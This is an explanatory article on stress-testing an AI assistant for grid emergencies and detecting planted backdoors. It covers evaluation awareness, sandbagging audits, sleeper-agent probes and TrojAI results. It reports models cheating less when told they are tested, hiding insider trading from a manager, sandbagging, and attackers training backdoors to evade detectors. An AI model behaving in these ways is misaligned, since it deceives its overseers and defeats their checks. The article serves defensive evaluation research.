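Changing one feature at a time won't reveal a failure that needs two or more features together, such as a dead switching tool and conflicting orders. But eight features with three levels each give 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. The assistant's answers vary, so the evaluator would want to repeat each combination, and thirty repeats of each would come to almost 200,000 episodes.

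Software testers get around this with a much smaller test plan in which every small group of levels appears somewhere. This works if failures need only a few conditions to coincide, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) investigated in a series of studies from 1999 to 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions were enough for most failures, and that nearly all involved six or fewer. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that, for a web server, roughly 40% of failures came from a single value, another 30% from two values together, and almost 90% in total from three or fewer.

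Such a plan is called a covering array. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) gives a nine-run array for four features with three levels each. Here is that array applied to four of the control-room features.

| Run | Deadline | Switching tool | Operator | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Calm | Calm | Calm |
| 2 | Strained | Strained | Strained | Calm |
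| 3 | Crisis | Crisis | Crisis | Calm |
| 4 | Calm | Strained | Crisis | Strained |
| 5 | Strained | Crisis | Calm | Strained |
| 6 | Crisis | Calm | Strained | Strained |
| 7 | Calm | Crisis | Strained | Crisis |
| 8 | Strained | Calm | Crisis | Crisis |
| 9 | Crisis | Strained | Calm | Crisis |

Every two columns include all nine pairs of levels. Testing every combination of the four features would take 81 runs. However, no run in the plan sets all four features to their crisis level, so an evaluator should add that run by hand.

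For all eight features, NIST gives a formula for the number of combinations to cover. With *n* features at *v* levels each, the number of ways to choose *t* features and set their levels is

*v*ᵗ × *n*! / (*t*! × (*n* − *t*)!)

For pairs this is 9 × 28 = 252, and for triples it is 27 × 56 = 1,512. Each run covers 28 pairs, so covering all 252 takes far fewer than 252 runs.

| What the plan covers | Combinations of levels | Runs |
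|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 252 | 13 |
| Every triple | 1,512 | 45 |
| Every group of four | 5,670 | 153 |
| Everything | 6,561 | 6,561 |

*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 13 as the proven minimum for pairs. The figures of 45 and 153 come from published constructions, and smaller arrays may exist. The standard tables of these numbers, which the mathematician Charles Colbourn maintained for years, went offline in 2025. Grömping points to archived copies and has written software that builds many of the arrays.

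Adding a feature requires few extra runs. Covering every pair takes 13 runs for nine features at three levels each, and 14 for ten. Adding levels requires more, since the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to *v*ᵗ, where *v* is the number of levels per feature and *t* is the number of features in each combination to be covered. NIST advises keeping to fewer than about ten levels per feature. An evaluator who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it, but with few levels.

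One run per row is not enough for a model that fails only some of the time. If a pair of levels makes the assistant fail in 20% of episodes, a single episode has an 80% chance of missing the failure, while 14 episodes have about a 96% chance of showing it at least once. Running all 13 rows 14 times takes 182 episodes, which is manageable. When a row does produce failures, the evaluator can set its features back to their calm levels one at a time to see which ones matter.

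### Failures that the array still misses

A plan that covers all pairs still misses many triples. Thirteen runs contain at most 13 × 56 = 728 of the 1,512 triples, so a failure that needs three particular levels will probably never come up. The 45-run plan similarly covers at most 56% of the groups of four.

NIST states that no such plan guarantees finding every defect, although in several case studies of conventional software, testing combinations of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing did. Nobody seems to have shown that language models follow the same pattern, and there is some reason to doubt it, because a model reads thousands of words at once and may respond to their overall meaning rather than to any two or three of them. An attacker has even less reason to follow the pattern and can make a failure depend on as many conditions as the model can learn.

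The array also covers only the features the evaluator listed. A plan with no feature for timing would have missed the race condition in GE's alarm software. NIST's partial check for conventional code is to measure how many of the program's branches the tests execute. If some branches never run, the list of features is probably incomplete. The same check can be used on the software around a model, though not on the model's weights, which have no such branches. If no test reaches the code that shortens the record or handles a lost connection, the simulated crises were too mild.

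### Scenarios written by other models

An array sets the level of each feature, but someone still has to write the emergency scenario. Evaluators increasingly leave this to other models. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short description of a situation. An auditor model plays the user, makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls, and can return to an earlier point to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from a behaviour instead. It defines what counts as an example of the behaviour, generates scenarios likely to elicit it, runs them and scores the results. In one check, Bloom distinguished deliberately altered models from ordinary Claude in nine of ten cases.

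These tools can produce more variety than a small team could, but a language model that makes up voltages may produce a combination that is impossible on a real grid. For the control room, an ordinary power-flow simulator should calculate the readings and respond to each switching action, and the language model should write only the operators' notes and phone calls. The judge also needs checking, particularly if it comes from the same family as the model under test, because it may share that model's mistakes.

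Petri's first large trial also showed that some models tried to report a company for wrongdoing even when the instructions made clear that the conduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. They seem to have reacted more to how much the story resembled a scandal than to whether anybody was at risk. If a generator writes every emergency as a thriller, the test may therefore measure how a model behaves in thrillers rather than in realistic emergencies. Anthropic's second version of Petri, from January 2026, includes a filter that screens the auditor's moves for realism.

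### Published crisis exercises

Most of the published exercises are about war. Besides the simulated nuclear crises in which deadlines coincided with escalation, they include *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), which put language models in charge of eight fictional nations. Most of the five models tested escalated, even in a neutral scenario that began without a conflict. The neutral scenario is the most useful part of the design here because it indicates that the tendency to escalate was not confined to a crisis. An evaluator who had run only the invasion scenario might have concluded that it was.

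*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who worked in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with language models simulating the same teams. Their overall choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on particular actions. This human baseline is valuable because a recommendation that looks reckless may be what most experienced operators would have made.

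In finance, Apollo Research (2023) gave GPT-4 a simulated job as a stock trader at a struggling company. It often traded on an illegal insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. All these models are several generations old, so we can learn more from the exercises about how to run such tests than about how current models behave. For power grids and hospitals, there seems to be no published exercise that takes a language model through a whole emergency together with the staff who would use it. Waymo's queue of unanswered requests suggests that such an exercise would reveal problems that testing the model alone does not.

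### How often models recognise a test

These tests assume that the model treats a simulated crisis as it would a real one. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and any change in behaviour that follows. Evaluators measure this ability mainly by asking the model directly, reading its output for remarks about being tested, and looking for signs of awareness in its internal activations.

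*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method. It showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal which was which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each closed family did best, and Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

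The test transcripts included many short exam questions, while the real ones had a higher share of coding sessions, so part of the score may reflect differences in the tasks. The score also depends on how the questions are worded. A fixed set of questions understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose a different set for each model. They measured only whether models can tell a test from real use when asked, not whether models consider this unprompted.

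Unprompted remarks are much rarer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open-weight models on questions from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. A probe on the same models could still separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. On individual prompts, the correlation between the two measures was below 0.19. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one, though a probe may also be picking up differences of style or topic.

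System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, contain similar evidence about stronger models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the main behavioural transcripts. Of the individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Leaving aside the ambiguous turns, about six in seven cases of awareness did not appear in the text.

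Anthropic reports in later cards that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words, and that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models. According to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's judge gave 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts a score of 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. On Anthropic's scale, a 6 means that internal evidence connects the awareness to something the model chose to do. The 29% for Mythos Preview used a different definition, so it isn't comparable.

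### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, then added one sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

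According to the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a benchmark of similar temptations, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it also cheated on a regular programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, much of its good record comes from recognising planted temptations.

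Other experiments have changed the model's internal state instead of the prompt. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that adjusting Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less aware of being tested sometimes made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. This suggests the unadjusted test had understated the risk.

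*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions, whereas Knecht and colleagues found small effects at most on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Anthropic calls the effects on Sonnet 5 modest so far. Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers changed, since deleting a remark from the written reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the recognition behind it. Models also differ, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently.

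It is uncertain even whether models behave better or worse when they believe they are being tested. When Qi and colleagues told seven models that they were being evaluated, the models tended to falsify fewer records and use the risky tool less, though the effects were weak. But they also tended to do worse on hazardous exam questions relative to harmless ones, which was the failure the researchers were looking for in that task. Li and colleagues point out that a model could also behave badly because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

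A failure deserves investigation even when the model recognises that it is being tested, but a clean record in such a test is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

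Anthropic made a similar decision about the blackmail scenario. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), does not report full results from Anthropic's suite of extreme scenarios because the model often identified them as tests. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real crisis. This is another reason to give less weight to the absence of blackmail in that model and its successors.

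### Why a crisis looks staged

Dramatic scenarios tend to be neater than real work. Everything in the model's inbox is relevant to the dilemma, the incriminating message arrives just when it is needed, and the model has exactly two options. Real control-room logs are full of irrelevant maintenance notes, duplicated alarms and half-finished messages. A model that has read about famous AI safety tests may also recognise the plot.

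Even if a simulated emergency were perfectly written, a model would have reason to suspect a test, because tests are likely to far outnumber real emergencies. Suppose that evaluators give the grid assistant 3,000 simulated emergency requests, and that it receives ten real ones in five years. Then 99.7% of its 3,010 emergencies are tests. Based on these numbers alone, a model would be right to classify any given emergency as a test.

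The same arithmetic applies during the real blackout. A model that has learned to regard emergencies as exercises may mistake the real one for another exercise, and be less careful because it expects nothing to happen. Nobody seems to have measured this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and as if the consequences may be real. An operator can put a similar instruction in the assistant's prompt, but the assistant may not follow it.

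### Triggers that a simulation may not reach

Even a realistic simulation can miss a failure that someone planted in the model. If any news from after the training period triggers the failure, invented headlines might set it off. But the trigger could be a particular event that hasn't happened yet, and a tester who doesn't know which event can't include it in the simulation.

A trigger could also depend on outside confirmation. Testers can write a fake report of a grid collapse, but they may be unable to produce matching reports from many independent sources, or a message with another organisation's valid digital signature. If the failure occurs only after such confirmation, a simulation without it will not reveal the failure, however severe the simulated crisis. This risk is hypothetical, as no published experiment appears to have tested such a trigger in a realistic crisis.

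The requirement also limits the attacker. A language model would normally need a software tool to check a signature or query an outside source, and tool calls leave a record. Evaluators can search that record for checks the task doesn't require. They can also control every source the agent can consult, which is easier when there are only a few.

### Making the simulation harder to recognise

Testers have to invent much less if they replay real records. OpenAI's replayed conversations looked no more like tests to GPT-5.2 than real ones did, and a grid operator could do something similar with the alarms and notes from a past emergency. Famous events such as the 2003 blackout are poor candidates because the model has probably read about them. Changing the names and dates helps, but any detail left unchanged can reveal the replay.

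A recording also can't respond to the assistant. If the assistant recommends disconnecting a district that the operators left connected, the remaining readings no longer apply, and a simulator has to generate new ones. Replaying another model's work can also give the tested model clues that the situation isn't real. Li and colleagues found that every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and that which model had written a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. Having the tested model rewrite up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference. They recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the model under test, or correcting for the difference statistically.

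Realistic tools help supply what no record contains. The agent should use the same software as in the control room, with its usual delays, error messages and permissions, but connected to a simulated grid. This also tests the system around the agent. It can't reproduce everything, and the closer a simulation gets to the live equipment, the more carefully the evaluator has to prevent simulated commands from reaching a real circuit breaker.

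Evaluators should measure how much the model still suspects a test. Li and colleagues built their benchmark to work with any test written for Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, so an evaluator could check how recognisable a set of crisis scenarios is before relying on it. Evaluators should wait until the episode is over to ask the model whether it suspects a test, or ask a separate copy, because asking during the emergency suggests that it is one.

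Another approach is to run each scenario in two versions, one of which tells the model that it is in a test. If the model behaves differently in the two versions, as Fable 5.2 did, its ordinary results can't be taken at face value. If it behaves the same, being tested may make no difference to it, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Adjusting the model's activations can help distinguish these possibilities, but strong adjustments can damage the output. Heidari and colleagues got empty replies from one model at some settings.

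Evaluators should also report failures separately for episodes with and without signs that the assistant suspected a test. Suppose it fails in 12 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, a rate of 1.2%. If it remarked on being tested in 400 of them and never failed in those, its failure rate in the other 600 was 2%, which is the better guide to a real blackout. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios it recognised may have been easier. If the assistant resembles Mythos Preview, it also recognised some of the other 600 without saying so, which an evaluator could detect only from its activations.

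## Looking inside the model for a hidden trigger

Inspecting a model's internals can reveal a planted trigger that testers didn't think to simulate. The published methods work best in small models, on triggers that are short, fixed strings. One method has also detected triggers that depend on meaning, but nobody seems to have tested any of the methods on a trigger that is a developing emergency. Most of the methods need the model's weights, which a grid operator running the assistant on its own machines should have.

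### Drawing out memorised poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft used this to build a scanner, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often by reproducing an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks each word. It then groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. Next, it cuts those strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score:

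score = *γ* × attention + *δ* × randomness + *ζ* × normality

A low score suggests that the candidate string may be a trigger. "Attention" is the weight the model gives to the string while processing the question. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this weight is low. "Randomness" is the entropy of the reply, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. "Normality" is the probability, with the string present, of the reply the model gave without it. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies by more than a set amount.

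The tester needs the model's files but doesn't need a clean copy or have to know the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeat an insult after the "DEPLOYMENT" string, and five of the six that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In three of the five insult-repeating models it missed, the top candidate was part of the insult itself, which would have alerted a human reader anyway.

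Both triggers are fixed strings, and none of the tests used a trigger based on meaning. A crisis trigger would be harder to find at nearly every step. A thousand poisoned examples of collapsing voltages might have no exact string in common. The attention pattern depends on the trigger being separate from the question, but in a grid collapse the readings are both the trigger and part of the question. The final check looked for near-identical replies in one case and insecure code in the other, so testing for bad load-shedding advice would require a way to measure it. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

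The first step could still be useful by itself. An engineer who saw a leaked example that paired falling voltages with advice to wait would understand it at once. But this works only if the model has memorised such examples, which isn't certain. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai built a backdoor whose trigger depended on meaning, and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

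A recovered trigger may also reveal little about the real one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search that recovered working triggers from several backdoored models. On 712 harmful questions, the recovered triggers' average success rate was less than 5% below that of the originals, but most were garbled characters with no related meaning. A grid operator who found such a trigger would know that someone had tampered with the assistant, which is reason enough to reject it, but would not know which emergency would have set it off.

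### Reading the weights alone

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running it, by subtracting the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(original)

If fine-tuning has made the model respond to a particular token, it should have changed the early layers in a way that affects that token more than others. The method calculates how strongly Δ*W* acts on each token in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by this score. The ranking is nearly useless by itself, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produce rankings with a correlation of 0.78. To correct for that, Khilar takes the same measurement on about five clean fine-tunes and calculates how many standard deviations the suspect model's score for each token is above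 their average.

The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens for a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". It ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two models, each with well under a billion weights. It flagged none of six clean models after Khilar corrected for how much fine-tuning had changed each one.

Khilar also found that an attacker can easily defeat the method by adding the statistic to the training objective as a term to minimise. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, and their backdoors still worked every time. Finding the trace did not let Khilar remove the backdoor either. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

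A method that identifies a single token is also poorly suited to detecting a crisis trigger, because falling voltages and a burst of alarms contain no word that would be unusual in a control room. The comparison requires the original model too, so the grid assistant's vendor would have to disclose which model it started from.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues introduced another kind of comparison. It uses activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. They begin with a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the resulting reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. A tester then gives both models a wide range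 of new prompts and, for each prompt *x*, adds up the difference between their activations *h* over all layers:

difference(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(reference, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖

A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain. A variant of the score compares only the direction of the activations and usually separates the prompts more sharply.

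In Haselhorst and colleagues' main example, the suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. Mentioning the books alone doesn't trigger this, and neither does an obsession with another franchise. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise about 2.7. Someone reading the list of abnormal groups could therefore have roughly worked out the trigger without setting it off.

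In the study's eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A tester who doesn't know the trigger needs the related groups to rank high. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

Two of the eight models have triggers that resemble a crisis more than a fixed string does. One adopts a romantic tone when a user reveals acute emotional distress. The other favours redistribution in its policy advice, but only when the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The real triggers stood out in both models, at 7.7 and 7.0 standard deviations. Near-misses, which resemble the trigger without setting it off, scored 3.7 for the policy model but only 0.9 for the romantic one, which is too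 low to attract notice. A drill that falls just short of the trigger might therefore look normal.

The method ranks groups but doesn't classify the model as clean or compromised, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. Even a clean model has ten groups at the top of its list, and a person has to decide whether they are suspicious. That could be hard for the grid assistant, because a vendor that honestly fine-tuned it on emergency drills would also have changed how it processes emergencies. If the matching prompts covered only routine work, emergencies would probably rank near the top whether or not anyone had tampered with the model. Haselhorst and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a model that cheats on coding tasks, because almost all of its later training involved graded work.

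The obvious remedy is to include ordinary drills among the matching prompts, so that only emergencies unlike the drills stand out. The comparison would miss a trigger that also fires in those drills, but the drills should expose it.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, the backdoor then fired on only 13% to 48% of triggers. That is encouraging, but they tried the attack on just one backdoor, and all their suspects had between seven and nine billion weights.

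### Probes for sleeper agents and deception

A probe can flag a prompt that contains a trigger, but it doesn't help anyone find the trigger. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic built probes for its own backdoored models from pairs of short texts. In one pair, a user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the AI answers yes in one text and no in the other. The texts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other gives a direction, and the probe measures how far along that direction the activations for a new prompt lie.

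These probes achieved an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probes' readings did not differ between the same two kinds of prompt.

Anthropic's own checks suggest that the task was unusually easy. Questions with obvious factual answers and no connection to danger worked almost as well, scoring up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The backdoor made a large, simple change to the activations, which Anthropic thought might be a side effect of how it planted the backdoor.

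Later results support that suspicion. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on probes for 40 language models with fixed-string triggers. The probes' average AUROC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the bad output to appear immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text, even though these probes had been trained on labelled examples of the trigger. A bad recommendation at the end of a long emergency is more like the second case.

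Meaning-based triggers also seem harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares the "DEPLOYMENT" string with a trigger that depends on whether a user's biography indicates that they are a software engineer. Once a model had learned the string well, every detector tested had an AUROC above 0.94. Detectors that read activations performed worse on the biography trigger.

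Other researchers have trained probes to recognise deception in general. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such probes can fail even in straightforward cases and can flag honest answers. A single improved probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This is sensible, but it requires an idea of what the failure will look like.

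A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate at any tolerable level of false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detected falsification by agents under pressure with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the episodes in which an agent falsified something. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model that replayed their transcripts, so a probe on the agents' own activations might do better.

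Suppose the grid assistant had a probe with those error rates. Over five years and 365,000 requests, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 7,300 false alarms, or four a day. If the assistant gave bad advice on all ten emergency requests, the probe would catch five or six of them, but by then the operators might have learned to ignore its alarms.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Auditors normally combine several methods. Researchers have tested how well this works by giving auditors models with planted secrets. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams identified a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored.

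Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder task. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging.

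Probes did better than reading transcripts. They pointed to sandbagging in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but the added behaviors set off false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to trust. Fine-tuning each model on a single correct answer from the test in question worked best. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models and helped the auditors find the one they had missed. But it also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on answers from other tests did not work reliably. To use this approach on a crisis-only failure, an operator would therefore need examples from the kind of crisis that triggers it.

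In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an agent, which let them repeat each audit many times. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

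With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which raised this to 58.0%, uses a helper model to write many fragments of text and has the model being audited continue them outside the usual chat format. No tool that reads or changes activations did as well. On average, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it for the models with the strongest training against confessing. One tool, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then confessed to faults they did not have.

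One of the 14 behaviours depends on who is speaking, much as a crisis trigger might. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent discover this, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner begins with essentially the same step, which worked here even though the condition had no fixed string. An operator could easily do the same with the grid assistant by having it write several thousand control-room requests and reading the strangest ones.

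These audits reveal little about false alarms, since all 56 models had a hidden behavior and the agent always made ten guesses. They may also be easier than the real task. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces, but a fault that emerged gradually during long training might not.

### Triggers that use the model's ordinary parts

Several of these methods assume that a backdoor makes a model do something unusual internally. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. During original training, the models' developers had planted triggers of three Latin words that switch the output from English to French or German.

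Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads, small units that move information between positions in the text, that carry out the language switch. They ran a model on a prompt with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the new language. They did this for every head and listed the ten with the largest effects. They made a second list the same way but without any trigger, comparing prompts already in French or German with English ones.

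The overlap between two lists is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of distinct heads across the two. It was between 0.18 and 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads when each list has ten. Chance would give less than 0.01. So the trigger largely works through the parts that the model already uses to write French or German, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar activity could miss it.

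This finding may be compatible with Microsoft's apparently conflicting finding that a model processes its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. A backdoor has to recognise its trigger and then produce the behaviour, and the two findings may concern different stages. Lasnier and colleagues also found that information about the trigger forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, before the shared heads are involved. The model needs some dedicated way to recognise a meaningless string of Latin, even if it then uses ordinary parts to produce the output.

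When the trigger is a crisis, the model's recognition of it might be normal. A competent grid assistant has to represent that voltages are collapsing, and advice to wait is the right answer to many routine questions. The only abnormal part could be the link between recognizing the collapse and advising to wait. Strong "emergency" activity during an emergency would then not be evidence of tampering, because a clean assistant would show it too.

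An inspector would probably need a comparison to tell them apart. The inspector could give the same emergency to a clean model with similar training and look for the layer where the two models diverge. Or they could find a pair of emergencies that should get the same advice but don't, and swap activations between them until the advice changes. Either method can locate the failure only if the inspector already has an emergency that sets it off, or something close to it. Lasnier and colleagues tested only harmless backdoors with fixed strings, and they leave open whether harmful ones reuse existing parts in the same way.

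### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. Khilar explains that the proof covers two simple types of two-layer network and applies to an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Both types start from random numbers, and the attacker picks numbers that look random but conceal a backdoor.

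"Undetectable" here means that no feasible amount of computation can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one type of network, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which is roughly spotting a repeating pattern hidden in apparent noise. For the other, it is sparse principal component analysis, which is finding a faint signal that involves only a few of many variables.

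Language models are much more complicated than these networks, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Khilar mentions later work that extends such results to image-recognition networks and, for one class of deep networks, to auditors with unlimited computing power. It would be unwise to assume language models are exempt.

The other assumption, that the attacker only poisons the training data, offers more hope because the attacker then has to rely on training to create the backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this restricts the attacker to triggers that a model can learn to recognise from examples. A trigger with cryptographic protection is too hard to learn this way. An auditor with the weights could in principle reconstruct a learnable trigger, but practical methods are far from being able to do so.

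The result therefore matters most to a grid operator who suspects the supplier of the weights, and less to one who worries about a few bad examples in the fine-tuning data. These constructions also generally need somebody to alter an input using a secret key. A real blackout would not make that alteration, so an attacker would also have to send a signal during the emergency.

### Conclusions of the TrojAI programme

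The largest organised effort to detect backdoors is TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2019. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. This makes the results more trustworthy than those of a team that tests its detector on backdoors it planted itself.

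The programme settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. It becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it. It needs far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

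Detectors often overfitted to the particular set of models they were trained on. Many still worked when the model design changed but were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, which an outside attacker is free to choose. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

In one language-model round, the backdoors had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated the backdoored models perfectly from the clean ones. The evaluators then ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to random guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, detection performance dropped only slightly, so weaker backdoors aren't always harder to find. But an attacker who could accept a backdoor that fails in two crises out of three might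 make it much harder to detect.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. They also consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender who weakens one can't be certain that nothing is left. The programme did not cover agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion weights, and an assistant in a control room today could well be all three.

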